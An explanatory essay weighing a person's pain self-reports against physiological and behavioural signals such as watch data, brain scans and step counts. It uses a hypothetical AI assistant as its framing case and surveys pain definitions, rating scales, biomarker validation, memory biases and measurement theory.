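# Should AI systems trust a person's self-report or their physiological and behavioural data?

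## What a pain report and a bodily signal each measure

An AI system that tries to serve a person's wellbeing can learn about it from self-report and from observed signals. Self-report is what the person says, or marks on a scale, about their own experience. Observed signals are physiological or behavioural data other than the person's own account, such as heart rate, brain activity, facial movement or choices. When the two disagree, as they often do, some people would take the person's word, some would let the observed signals correct it, and some would combine them. Medicine has argued over the same conflict for decades when assessing pain, so much of the evidence is about pain.

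Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that their back pain is 8 out of 10. The assistant can also read the user's watch, which shows a calm heart rate and 9,000 steps since the morning. It has to decide what to believe about the pain and, separately, what to do. It might ask more questions, suggest rest or exercise, or urge a visit to a doctor. If it discounts a true report, someone with a serious problem may go without help. If it treats every 8 as an emergency, it may push someone who is coping towards drugs or surgery that carry risks. Whether it is ever justified in overruling the user based on the watch data depends partly on what a pain rating, a pulse and a step count each measure.

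### Pain, nociception, report, behaviour and disability

The most widely used definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which adopted it in 1979 and revised it in 2020. A 14-member task force spent nearly two years on the new wording (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). Under the new definition, pain is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies real or possible injury to the body's tissues or resembles an experience that does. The resemblance clause means the definition includes pain for which nobody can find an injury.

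IASP publishes six notes with its definition of pain. In three of them, it says that "a person's report of an experience as pain should be respected," that pain should not be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons, and that a person or animal unable to communicate may still be in pain.

The 1979 note said that if people regard their experience as pain, and report it the way they would report pain from an injury, others should accept it as pain. A 2019 draft of the new note said "accepted as such and respected", but after a public consultation that drew 808 responses, the task force kept only "respected". Some comments on that note concerned people who misrepresent pain for gain, though Raja and colleagues do not attribute the cut to them. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, who criticise the definition,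 conclude that respecting a report is different from believing it. On their view, a clinician can respect a patient's distress and still decide that "pain" is the wrong name for it. The note therefore rules out dismissing the user, but it doesn't specify how much the assistant should believe.

The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues argued in a letter to the task force that the 1979 definition confused what it is to be in pain with how anyone can tell that someone is. Pain is the experience, while words, physiology, behaviour and brain activity are all evidence of it, and any of them can fail to match it.

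Nociception is the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus. A surgeon's knife still triggers it under general anaesthesia, although the patient feels nothing. People can also feel pain where no tissue is being harmed. In phantom pain, the standard example, a person who has lost a leg feels pain in the missing foot. Pain can also arise from altered nociception without clear evidence of tissue damage or nerve disease. IASP calls this pain "nociplastic", and Raja and colleagues list low back pain among the conditions in which it probably plays a part.

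Cohen and colleagues dispute that pain ever occurs without nociception, which they call "necessary but not sufficient". They start from the 1979 remark that pain "most often" has a physical cause, which is weak support because it doesn't show that pain always has one. A review they also cite is better support, because it found no convincing demonstration of pain without nociception. But to cover nociplastic pain, they have to widen the definition of nociception beyond nerve signals to include the immune system's interaction with the nerves. Even if they're right, a calm pulse on a watch would not show that this wider process was absent.

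A person can be in pain without reporting it. Newborns have no words for pain. Adults can also leave it unmentioned. In *Painful subjects*, a 2026 study of people with Ehlers-Danlos syndromes (inherited disorders of connective tissue), one participant had sometimes not mentioned back pain because they didn't know that other people lived without it. People can also report pain they don't feel, without lying. According to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, some emergency patients whom doctors had asked to rate their chest pain told researchers that they felt pressure rather than pain.

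Pain behaviour includes wincing, limping, groaning and guarding a sore limb. A footballer trying to win a free kick may show plenty of it and feel nothing. Disability, the loss of the ability to do things, is distinct from both pain and pain behaviour. A stroke can paralyse an arm painlessly, and many people in pain carry on with their usual activities. *Innovations in acute and chronic pain biomarkers* (Mackey, Aghaeepour and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 50 to 100 million US adults have chronic pain. Just over 20 million have the high-impact kind, which substantially restricts work, social life or self-care for six months or more. By those figures, about 60% to 80% of adults with chronic pain do not have restrictions on that scale.

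The 9,000 steps are decent evidence that the user can get about, but much poorer evidence of how the back feels. The heart rate is even weaker evidence of that, since fitness, medication, anxiety and climbing stairs all change it. Even a medical scan often can't settle how much pain someone feels. Raja and colleagues cite the mismatch between what people with knee osteoarthritis report and what images of their knees show. GIRFT's *What matters to patients* (2026), a guide to chronic pain from an NHS England programme, likewise says that test results can be normal when someone is in pain.

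### The 0 to 10 scale

The user's 8 comes from the numeric rating scale. *Pain Without Words*, a 2026 paper on emergency care, describes the usual form, in which the patient rates their pain as a whole number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable pain). The scale is popular largely because it takes only seconds to use. People with low numeracy, cognitive impairment or a poor grasp of the clinic's language can find it hard to use.

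Researchers often treat pain scores as if they were measurements in centimetres. Djordjevic and Saab (2024), in *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, object to two assumptions, that the scores are cardinal and that they are certain. On a cardinal scale, equal gaps represent equal amounts, but asking people to rate their pain doesn't guarantee this. A person may mean that 8 is worse than 6 without meaning that a fall from 8 to 6 brings as much relief as a fall from 4 to 2, and there is no reason to think an 8 is twice a 4. The scores can also be uncertain. A physician who became a patient wrote in KFF Health News that, after thinking about hips, thighs and a numb shoulder, the writer would choose a number "mostly arbitrarily" and offer "Three or four?"

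Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Mackey and colleagues call pain ratings and questionnaires only moderately reliable, even with intensive training for the people who fill them in. Some of the variation is random, as when a patient wavers between three and four, but some is systematic. Doctors interviewed for *Palliative medicine physicians’ experiences using the Numeric Rating Scale for pain assessment* (2026) had noticed that patients sometimes give different numbers to staff of different professions. ACEP Now describes emergency patients who feared that a lower number would keep staff from taking them seriously. We can't tell from interviews in hospitals whether people shade their numbers for a software assistant, or in which direction.

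The pain scale is weakest when used to compare people, because its top is the worst pain a person can imagine, and that depends on their experience. A pain scientist writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gives the example of a patient who has never been seriously injured and so gives high ratings more readily than one who has survived severe burns. A participant in *Painful subjects* made a similar point from the perspective of someone who gives lower ratings: "Me having a five is probably you having an 11". Most participants in that study had begun to adjust their ratings to what they thought clinicians expected, so the ratings also reflected those guesses. *Advancing equitable pain care worldwide requires progress in low- and middle-income settings*, a 2026 review, adds that "worst imaginable pain" may not mean much in some cultures, and that people struggle to average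 their pain over a long period.

The scale should work better for comparing one person's reports, because many of these quirks then stay roughly fixed. If this user said 4 yesterday and 8 today, something has probably got worse. But an experience such as a kidney stone could change the user's idea of a 10, and pain that comes and goes is hard to capture in a single number.

A high pain rating also doesn't show what the person wants done. John Markman, a pain researcher at the University of Rochester, and colleagues asked 537 patients whether their pain was tolerable, according to Healio's *Is your pain tolerable?* (2020). Almost four in five primary care patients with moderate pain said it was. So did 30 to 40% of those who rated their pain at 7 or more, according to the university's account in Medical Xpress (2020). "Tolerable" is vague, and some of those patients may have meant only that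 they had no choice. Still, the result makes the opening case look less strange, because a pain rating of 8 and a record of a long walk can both be accurate.

The palliative physicians have largely adapted to this. Their field used to give pain relief to anyone who rated their pain 3 or higher, but has since dropped that practice. They now commonly ask whether the patient wants relief and whether the present level is acceptable. They question low numbers as well as high ones, asking again when a patient gives a low number but looks to be in pain. When they don't believe a 9 or 10, though, some write a comment beside the number, which lets the next doctor judge the disagreement. Others leave the number out of the record, so the next doctor can't see that there was a disagreement.

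### Biomarkers and the numbers used to judge them

A biomarker is a measured bodily characteristic that indicates a state, a disease or a response to treatment. How useful a biomarker is depends on its purpose, and Mackey and colleagues, following a glossary from US health agencies, sort biomarkers by use into seven types. A diagnostic biomarker detects a condition. For example, researchers have used patterns of brain activity to detect brief pain that they induced in the laboratory. A monitoring biomarker tracks a condition over time, such as during recovery from surgery. A predictive biomarker identifies people likely to respond to a particular treatment, such as an opioid. The other four types concern the future course of a condition, the risk of developing it, the body's response to a treatment, and side effects.

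Mackey and colleagues include movement tracking among their behavioural markers, as a measure of pain-related disability or function. A step count could be useful for monitoring pain but close to useless for diagnosing it. A postal worker might walk 12,000 steps on a good day and 9,000 on a bad one, while an office worker walks 4,000 and 1,000. Both walk less when they have more pain, so step counts allow within-person prediction, which means telling when one person has more pain than at another time. They don't allow between-person prediction, or telling who has more pain than whom, because the postal worker walks more on a bad day than the office worker does on a good one. The assistant in the opening case can't infer much from 9,000 steps until it knows how much this user normally walks.

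To test any such signal, researchers need a ground truth, which is the measurement they treat as correct when they train or check another one. If a program estimates pain from faces and its developers score it against patients' ratings, the ratings are the ground truth, so an estimate of 5 for a patient who said 8 counts as an error of 3. For pain, the ground truth is nearly always self-report, which has all the weaknesses described above.

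Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If steps and pain ratings correlate at −0.3, more steps tend to go with lower ratings, but a straight-line relation with steps accounts for only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in ratings.

The main measures of a test's accuracy on a yes-or-no question are sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears. Suppose a watch-based test for severe pain has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 people take it, of whom 100 are in severe pain. That 10% is the base rate, the frequency of the condition in the group. The test would flag 80 of the 100 people in severe pain and 90 of the 900 others. Only 80 of the 170 people flagged would be in severe pain, which gives a positive predictive value of 47%. In a pain clinic where half the patients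 have severe pain, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 89% because the base rate is higher.

### Malingering and preference inference

Someone who looks at the user's watch data may suspect malingering, which means deliberately inventing or grossly exaggerating symptoms for an external gain such as money or leave. Researchers disagree about how common it is. Psychologists use validity tests to assess whether a person's answers or effort are credible, but these tests do not measure intent. A watch does not measure it either, so a calm pulse alongside a pain rating of 8 does not establish a motive.

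The steps can also be read as a choice. Preference inference means estimating what a person wants or values from their statements, ratings, choices or other signals. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices suggest they want. This user's walk shows at most that walking seemed better than the alternatives available that day. They may have walked despite a bad back because they had a shift to finish or because a physiotherapist had told them to keep moving.

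Choices can still carry information about pain that ratings miss. The economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had participants price pain in money. According to Pain News Network's *On a Scale of 1 to 10…*, the prices separated low from high pain more clearly than ratings did and showed the effect of pain relief more consistently. The researchers also found prices better for comparing people. Yet different participants put different prices on the same pain, and a price presumably depends on how much the person needs the money. In a clinical trial, random assignment spreads such differences across the groups, but an assistant with one day of data from one user can't rely on this.

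## The case for taking the person's word

In 1968 the American nurse Margo McCaffery defined pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is", present whenever and wherever the person says so. According to ONS Voice, a publication of the Oncology Nursing Society, her definition became a touchstone for clinicians. Nursing textbook chapters such as *Comfort Basic Concepts* still include a version of it. If the user rated their back pain an 8, an assistant that followed McCaffery's rule would take the pain to be an 8, whatever the watch showed.

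McCaffery was responding to the undertreatment of pain. Five years later, Marks and Sachar found that 73% of medical inpatients had moderate to severe pain. Clinicians who decide how much a wound ought to hurt will leave some patients without relief, and McCaffery's rule takes that decision away from them. The philosopher Charles Djordjevic calls the definition a dogma in *Pain cannot (just) be whatever the person says* (2023) and objects that undertreatment persists despite it. Continued undertreatment is weak evidence against the rule, because nurses can learn it without following it, and a nurse who believes a patient may still be unable to prescribe anything.

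Researchers had begun to rely on patients' own ratings before McCaffery. Djordjevic's *When, How, and Why Did "Pain" Become Subjective?* (2023) traces the practice to the anaesthetist Henry Beecher. Earlier researchers had tried to calculate pain from its cause, using formulas such as the psychologist Stanley Stevens's power law, S = kI^a. Here S is the strength of the sensation, I is the intensity of the stimulus, k is a constant and a depends on the kind of stimulus. If a is 1, doubling the stimulus doubles the sensation, whoever the person is.

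Beecher saw badly wounded soldiers in the Second World War who reported no pain. He also found that the effects of painkillers depended on whether the researcher knew what was in the syringe. He considered measuring pain by behaviour alone, but rejected that as "a kind of nihilism" because it meant ignoring what people said. Even Stevens relied on people's word, since he fitted his exponents to the numbers they gave for how strong a stimulus felt.

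### The validation argument

Some of the firmest defenders of pain ratings are researchers who use brain scanners. Robinson, Staud and Price (2013), in *Pain Measurement and Brain Activity*, were answering colleagues who hoped that imaging would replace self-report. Their paper supplies most of an argument that runs as follows:

1. Pain is an experience.
2. Researchers build and test a pain biomarker by its agreement with people's reports of that experience.
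3. A measure that owes its credibility to agreement with reports cannot count against a report.
4. So where a biomarker and a report conflict, the biomarker has no independent standing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a seeming truism that pain is an experience, although people also talk about pains as if they were located in the body. Langland-Hassan, in *Pain and Incorrigibility*, uses an old joke to separate these two ways of talking. If you hit your thumb with a hammer, there is a pain in your thumb, but if you then put your thumb in a bucket of ice, there isn't a pain in the bucket. A doctor may well know more than the patient about the damage to the thumb, but the rating of 8 is about what the patient feels. That feeling stays the same even if a clinician decides, as Cohen and colleagues would allow, that "pain" is the wrong name for it.

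The claim that researchers validate biomarkers against self-reports is also hard to dispute. Researchers came to use brain scans as measures of pain because activity in certain regions rose and fell with people's pain ratings. They could instead test a scan against the temperature of a heated probe, but a match would show only that the scan tracked heat.

This dependence also limits how well a scan can do. In standard measurement theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, provided their random errors are unrelated. If ratings had a reliability of 0.9 and scans 0.6, the highest possible correlation would be √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73, even if both measured the same thing.

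Michael Robinson's laboratory compared the reliability of pain ratings and brain scans, as he recounts in IASP's *Brain Image Biomarkers for Pain*. Healthy volunteers rated painful heat during functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Their ratings were highly reliable, but the scans were only modestly reliable. He thought the scans were good enough for studying the brain but not for diagnosing a patient. Mackey and colleagues' lower opinion of ratings doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because a controlled burst of heat is easier to rate consistently than back pain that changes through the day.

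His team then tried to distinguish people with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain, from people without it. They classified 90 to 100% of them correctly from single ratings of pain or mood, while their best result from brain data was in the 70s. The comparison favoured the ratings, though, because doctors diagnose fibromyalgia largely from what patients tell them.

The step most open to doubt is the claim that a measure validated by reports can never be evidence against a report. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched felt warmth, and now use them to correct that feeling. The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire replies, in IASP's *Is an objective brain measure of pain possible?*, that a normal temperature can refute a fever but not the patient's claim to feel feverish. But a biomarker fitted to the feeling itself might still reveal a careless report of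 it. Suppose a scan-based estimate had come within a point of one woman's pain ratings on 200 occasions, and then differed from her rating by five. It would be odd to insist that the 200 matches gave no reason to doubt her latest rating.

It would be just as hasty to conclude that she was wrong. Robinson, Staud and Price cite people who lack an entire cerebral hemisphere and can still locate and rate pain on both sides of the body. They also cite a study in which patterns of pain-related brain activity changed between two baseline sessions although pain intensity did not. The woman may have misread the scale, or her brain may have produced the same pain in a different way. Nobody could tell which from the scan alone, so it would be sensible to ask her again. The step is therefore logically invalid, but it is fairly good advice about the biomarkers that exist.

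Robinson and his co-authors don't go as far as the argument's conclusion. They call reports and scans "imperfect accounts of pain" and deny that either is privileged over the other. But they offer a dilemma for anyone who wants to replace ratings with a brain measure. If the measure stayed the same when thoughts and expectations altered the pain, it would be less trustworthy than a rating. If it matched ratings perfectly, it would be cheaper to ask. The dilemma doesn't cover people who can't answer, such as very young children and some people with dementia, and Robinson and his co-authors accept that scans might one day stand in for their ratings. For most other patients, the dilemma is persuasive. Even *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a 2018 review, concedes that asking is usually simpler.

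Robinson and his co-authors are less convincing when they argue that ratings contain little error. They point out that about half of the variation in clinical pain ratings is predictable, so it can't all be error. That rules out pure noise, but a consistent bias is predictable too. If frightened emergency patients always add two points so that staff will take them seriously, a researcher who knows who is frightened can predict the inflated scores. Better evidence for ratings is that they respond to treatment in many trials. Robinson and his co-authors also mention eye tests, which rely on what patients say they see and still correct vision to within a fraction of a dioptre, the unit of lens strength. But an optician can check whether the patient reads the letters correctly, and a clinician can't check a pain rating that way.

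The dispute reached *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026. Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026), in *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, value brain imaging for studying the mechanisms of pain, but hold that "the gold standard of measuring pain will always be the self-report". Woo (2026), in *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age*, lists their reasons: pain varies with the person and the situation, different brain processes can produce the same result, one brain region can serve several functions, and scanning methods have technical limits.

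Those findings about brains and scanners can't support the word "always" by themselves. The idea that pain is an experience gives it more support. Anyone proposing a new standard would have to show that it tracked what people feel, and would have to ask people to find that out.

Woo has long worked on pain biomarkers, yet he agrees with Vollert and colleagues that none can prove or disprove another person's pain. He disagrees that this makes the work futile, and wants biomarkers to add to what patients say. Researchers who build biomarkers also declare in the Pain Neuroimager Manifesto that these must never override a person's report. Such statements are more persuasive from these researchers than from a critic of brain imaging, because the researchers would gain influence if doctors and courts treated their measures as decisive.

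### Authority and testimonial injustice

Defenders of self-report also have moral reasons, including respect for a person's authority over their own life. The user has to live with the back pain and with the side effects of any treatment, so the user should decide whether relief is worth the side effects. An assistant that quietly changed the 8 to a 4 before passing it to a doctor would take part of that decision away. The same goes for low ratings. If someone says their pain is a 2 and they want to keep gardening, an assistant shouldn't cancel their plans because their phone detects a limp.

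But having the right to decide doesn't make a person correct. A surgeon has to accept a patient's refusal of an operation even if the patient is mistaken about the state of their spine. So the right to decide limits what the assistant may do far more than what it may believe. It also doesn't automatically oblige other people to do what the user asks. A doctor who accepts that a patient's pain is an 8 out of 10 can still decline to prescribe an opioid that would do more harm than good.

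The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than they should. One of her examples is the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves despite the evidence in his favour. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd applied the idea to medicine in *Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* (2014). They argue that people stereotype the ill as confused, overemotional or unreliable, and so discount what they say about their own illness, a subject the ill know unusually well. Woo adds that some people stop reporting pain because they expect disbelief.

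An assistant would commit this injustice, or at least reproduce it, if it gave less weight to an 8 because the user was a woman or had a history of depression. This could happen unintentionally, for example if its developers trained it on the notes of doctors who had discounted such patients. Checking a report against a watch isn't unjust in the same way, since a calm pulse has nothing to do with who the speaker is. But it becomes unjust if the assistant requires a matching pulse from only some users before believing them.

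Fricker asks hearers to notice their prejudice and correct for it, not to believe everything they hear. Testimonial injustice can even be a reason to want biomarkers. Woo argues that a careful measurement might help patients whose words doctors already discount, and notes that many people with chronic pain seek such tests. His argument works only if the clinics, insurers and courts that use the test don't count a negative result against these patients. Robinson, Staud and Price fear that scans will instead give doctors a new reason to dismiss patients, as normal orthopaedic findings already have for people with chronic back pain. An IASP task force (Davis et al., 2017) also raised legal and ethical concerns about using imaging to assess chronic pain.

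### Three strengths of deference

People who say "believe the patient" can mean that a patient's report cannot be wrong, that only the patient may correct it, or that it deserves belief until there is a specific reason to doubt it.

Taken literally, McCaffery's definition makes reports infallible. Some philosophers have defended a related claim about beliefs, that nobody can be mistaken in thinking they are in pain. Langland-Hassan examines a quick argument for this claim. If you believe you're in pain, it appears to you that you are, and if it appears to you that you're in pain, you are. But "appears" can refer to a belief or a sensation. If it refers to a belief, the second half of the argument assumes what it should prove, and if it refers to a sensation, the first half does.

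Langland-Hassan finds more promise in the idea that a sensation becomes pain only when the person judges it unpleasant. Two people move their hands towards a fire and have the same sensation, but one finds it painful while the other still finds it pleasantly warm. It seems natural to accept both judgements. He began as a sceptic and was surprised by how reasonable the idea looked, though he considers the case inconclusive.

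Even if he accepted it fully, it would protect only the belief that one is in some kind of pain, not the number 8 or a report that was a lie or a slip. Suppose the user types 8, then explains that they read the scale backwards and meant 2. If reports can't be wrong, the assistant has to accept two incompatible ratings of the same moment. At the least, it would record the 8 as a fact and have no reason to ask whether it was accurate.

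A more workable view is that reports can be wrong but nobody else may overrule them. McCaffery seems to have held something like this view in practice. In *Improving the Quality of Care Through Pain Assessment and Management*, a 2008 handbook chapter for nurses, Wells, Pasero and McCaffery call self-report the most reliable way to assess how intense pain is, which is a weaker claim than calling it infallible. They also write that nurses should never use behaviour or vital signs in its place when a patient can report. Vollert and colleagues and the signatories of the Manifesto are close to this position, at least when the competing evidence is a biomarker. Derbyshire's reply about fever also supports this view.

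On this view, the assistant could mention the 9,000 steps and ask whether the rating of 8 was for the pain now or at its worst. It would then record the user's answer, whether that was a revised rating of 6 or the same 8, however odd the watch data looked.

The weakest form of deference treats a report as true until there is a specific reason to doubt it. Fricker's account fits it well, because she objects to doubt based on prejudice but allows doubt based on evidence. Robinson, Staud and Price probably belong here too. They oppose dismissing ratings because of a scan, but they also deny that either source is privileged, so they can't always favour ratings when the two conflict.

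If anything unexpected counted as a specific reason to doubt a report, the assistant would end up trusting the watch over the person. A reasonable test is whether the evidence would be surprising if the report were true. A calm pulse and a long walk fail this test, since people with severe back pain can have both. A message reading "8, no pain at all today" gives the assistant a specific reason for doubt, because the user has probably confused the two ends of the scale. An assistant that trusted reports by default in this way would plan around the 8 in the opening case, and would query the 8 in that message before acting on it.

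## The case for letting observed signals correct the person

Few wrong reports contradict themselves as plainly as "8, no pain at all today". Suppose the user writes, "My back was an 8 all last week because of my new chair." They may be misremembering a week that had two bad days and five mild ones. They may remember the pain well but call it an 8 when they would normally call it a 5. They may blame the chair when the cause is a kidney stone. Or they may misreport the pain on purpose to get a week off work.

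Evidence that exposes one of these faults often can't expose another. A scan could find the stone without showing how bad the week felt. A diary kept during the week could reveal a memory error but not what caused the symptoms.

### Memory against moment-by-moment ratings

The best-known evidence that people misremember pain comes from a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Reza Shadmehr (2013) reports that they followed 154 patients through a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 through lithotripsy, which breaks up hardened masses such as kidney stones. Every 60 seconds, the patients marked how much pain they felt at that moment. About an hour after the procedure, they rated the total pain they had experienced.

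The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes, but *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports almost no correlation (0.03) between their length and patients' later ratings. Pain at the worst moment and pain in the final three minutes were much more closely related to remembered pain. *The problem with retrospective reports* (Borsook, 2011) gives correlations of 0.64 and 0.44. The average of the two had a correlation of 0.67, accounting for about 45% of the variation in what patients remembered.

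Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule. It implies that people can remember less pain from a procedure that hurt more in total. Suppose Ana rates her pain in four successive minutes of a procedure as 2, 5, 8 and 7, while Ben rates his as 2, 5, 8, 7, 4 and 2. Ben had the same four minutes as Ana plus two more minutes of pain, so his ratings add up to 28 and hers to 22. But the average of peak and end is 7.5 for Ana and 5 for Ben, so the rule predicts that Ben will remember less pain.

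*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this prediction in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. These patients rated the pain of their final minutes 1.7 on average, against 2.5 in the other group. They later rated the pain of the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9, so the added discomfort reduced the pain they remembered, though only by half a point.

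The same trial is a reason not to exaggerate how bad memory is. Patients' later ratings correlated more strongly with their average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with their peak pain (0.44) or their pain in the final minutes (0.33). People who had hurt more from minute to minute generally remembered more pain, though they largely ignored how long it had gone on.

Even that might not be a mistake, since a patient could reasonably take "total discomfort" to mean how bad things got. Kahneman answers with an experiment in which 32 volunteers held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, and the other in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then for another 30 while it warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Yet in unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people who compared descriptions of the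 two trials almost always preferred the shorter. So those 22 seem to have broken a rule they would themselves accept.

In the colonoscopy study, patients' own earlier ratings corrected their memories. This supports asking people sooner and more often, but it doesn't support trusting a pulse over a person's word, because the study used no biomarker. It came closest to testing an observed signal with 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure. An observer in the room estimated their discomfort every 60 seconds instead, and the peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with what the patients later remembered. That correlation is strong, but the observer could presumably hear the patients as well as see them. It also shows only that an observer can predict patients' memories, which are the reports in doubt.

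People also rely on how they feel now when they recall longer periods. Borsook describes research in which people recalling last week's pain started from their current pain and adjusted only if they had reason to think last week was different. If the user's back is bad today, a report of "an 8 all last week" may mostly reflect today's pain. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, conclude that memories of feelings have less authority than answers to a question such as "Does this hurt?", because remembering requires people to retrieve and combine many moments. An assistant would learn more about the user's week by asking once a day than by checking the watch on Sunday.

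### Errors about the present

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007) that people also make gross errors about their current experience, even when they are calm and thinking carefully.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is vision. The eye picks up fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, but most people believe they see a fairly wide stretch of their desk sharply at any one moment. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they can't tell a jack from a queen until the card is almost dead centre. This shows a limit on what people can detect, which isn't quite the same as what they experience. But after practising attending to the edges of their vision, most of the people Schwitzgebel has spoken to decide they were wrong about the experience too.

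He also describes a 2002 seminar where philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and feelings such as confidence. At the end, 17 believed that it did and 8 didn't. Unless their minds were very different, some of them were wrong about something they experienced all day. He says that when his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes, he sincerely looks for the anger and can't find it, but he is usually wrong.

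The dishes example is the only one of these in which an observed signal corrects the person. In the vision example, people changed their minds by introspecting more carefully, and in the seminar, nobody could settle the disagreement with outside evidence. Evidence that introspection is unreliable doesn't establish that any other source is more reliable.

Pain is also a hard case for Schwitzgebel. He admits that it's difficult to be badly wrong about a vivid pain, so he looks for errors at the margins. A mild pain can be hard to tell from an itch, and a footballer may sincerely deny being hurt. He even wonders whether some people with psychosomatic pain believe in a pain that isn't there. The best reply is that people can't help noticing strong pain, and they don't need a theory of what thinking feels like to do so. In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Brie Gertler argues that if you concentrate on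 how a gentle pinch feels, you can come to know something about your current experience. The same presumably holds for severe pain, such as that of a kidney stone.

This reply is a stronger defence of the claim to be in severe pain than of the rating of 8, since people can be right that a pain is severe and still rate it inaccurately.

Whole populations may misdescribe how they are doing. Across 18 wealthy Western countries, Kahneman and Riis found essentially no correlation (−0.03) between average self-rated health and life expectancy. The French rated their health much lower than Americans rated theirs, but lived three years longer. Life expectancy is a crude check on these ratings, since people can live a long time with painful joints. Still, Kahneman and Riis suspected that the French might understate their happiness too. They proposed comparing electrical activity in the left and right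 sides of the front of the brain, a measure other researchers had linked to positive and negative feelings. If both nations had the same readings but the French reported feeling worse, researchers could attribute the gap to how the French talk about feelings and correct for it.

This is one of the clearest proposals for letting a bodily signal correct what people say, but it assumes that the same reading goes with the same feeling in both countries. If it doesn't, the correction could erase a real difference in happiness. The researchers couldn't find this out by asking people, because those answers are what they set out to correct.

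### The thermometer reply

The proposal faces the validation argument, which holds that a measure can't be evidence against the reports used to validate it. Thermometers are a counterexample, and the philosopher Hasok Chang tells their history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early investigators accepted thermoscopes, devices that show warming and cooling without giving numbers, because they mostly agreed with touch. Investigators could then use thermoscopes to find cases where touch was inconsistent. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, Chang compares this to his scratched glasses, which still let him see their scratches in a mirror.

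The next difficulty was deciding which thermometer to trust. Another set of notes, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, reproduces figures from Chang for thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All of them agreed at 0°C and 100°C, because their makers had marked those points on each. But when the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one 26°C. Investigators would already have needed to know the true temperature to discover which liquid expanded evenly as it warmed. Pain researchers have the same problem, since they can't tell whether a brain signal rises evenly with pain unless they already know how much pain there is.

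In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided the problem by using a more modest test. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another across the whole scale, because thermometers that disagreed couldn't all be right. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. His test was possible because heat behaves in stable ways. Water at a given pressure boils at nearly the same temperature in Paris as in Toronto, so people could set their instruments by it without consulting each other.

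The philosopher Michael Pauen argues that strategies from the natural sciences can also work for studying the mind, including pain, and that flaws in people's reports therefore do not limit how accurate an outside measure could become. This is compatible with the ceiling on correlations between scans and ratings. If pain ratings have a reliability of 0.81, even a device that measured felt pain perfectly would correlate with them at only 0.9 (√0.81), and some of its disagreements with a patient would be due to the patient's mistakes. But a flawed device might have the same correlation, so researchers would need evidence other than the ratings to tell the two devices apart.

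Stable laws and agreement between independent instruments gave people reason to trust thermometers. Pain also has some regularities. Kahneman and colleagues think the power-law curves that Stevens fitted are similar enough between people to make such feelings measurable, and they suggest that the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant could serve as a natural zero. But Regnault's thermometers had a second fixed point, the boiling point of water, and severe pain has no equivalent. The curves also fail to hold outside the laboratory, as Beecher's study of wounded soldiers showed.

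A contributor to IASP's website notes that different kinds of pain measure also often correlate less well than one would expect, and that someone who grimaces may only be anticipating pain. *Decoding pain* (Lee, Lee and Woo, 2024) surveyed 57 studies that used brain imaging or electrical recordings to predict pain. The studies contained 129 trained models but only 44 independent tests, too few to compare methods systematically.

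Lee and colleagues therefore ran their own comparison. They scanned 124 healthy volunteers while giving each up to 96 bursts of heat, then used the same data to build models in different ways. Accuracy depended on how many pain-related brain regions a model included, how many people it was trained on, and how much the researchers averaged the data. They don't yet know how far these results apply to patients. The work is useful for designing models, but such models are still far from giving the same reading regardless of who builds them.

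Even if two pain models did agree, that might be weak evidence, because researchers usually fit both to ratings. If volunteers in every laboratory gave higher numbers when the experimenter looked worried, all the models could reproduce the exaggeration. Agreement between measures that don't share a source would be more convincing. Suppose a brain scan and the price someone would pay to avoid a repeat often differed from a rating in the same direction, and people tended to change the rating when they reconsidered it. That record would begin to justify using the scan to correct people, but no pain measure has one yet.

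However good scanners became, pain would still differ from temperature in another way. Kahneman and colleagues describe a demonstration with two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. Someone who puts a hand in each will eventually report that neither hand feels hot or cold. If they believe the pails are equally warm, a thermometer can show that they are wrong, but their report that the two hands feel alike is still true. Physicists could let measured temperature diverge from felt warmth because they wanted to know about the water. Doctors want to relieve what patients feel, so a pain measure that diverged from felt pain would be measuring the wrong thing.

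### Costly choices and safety sensors

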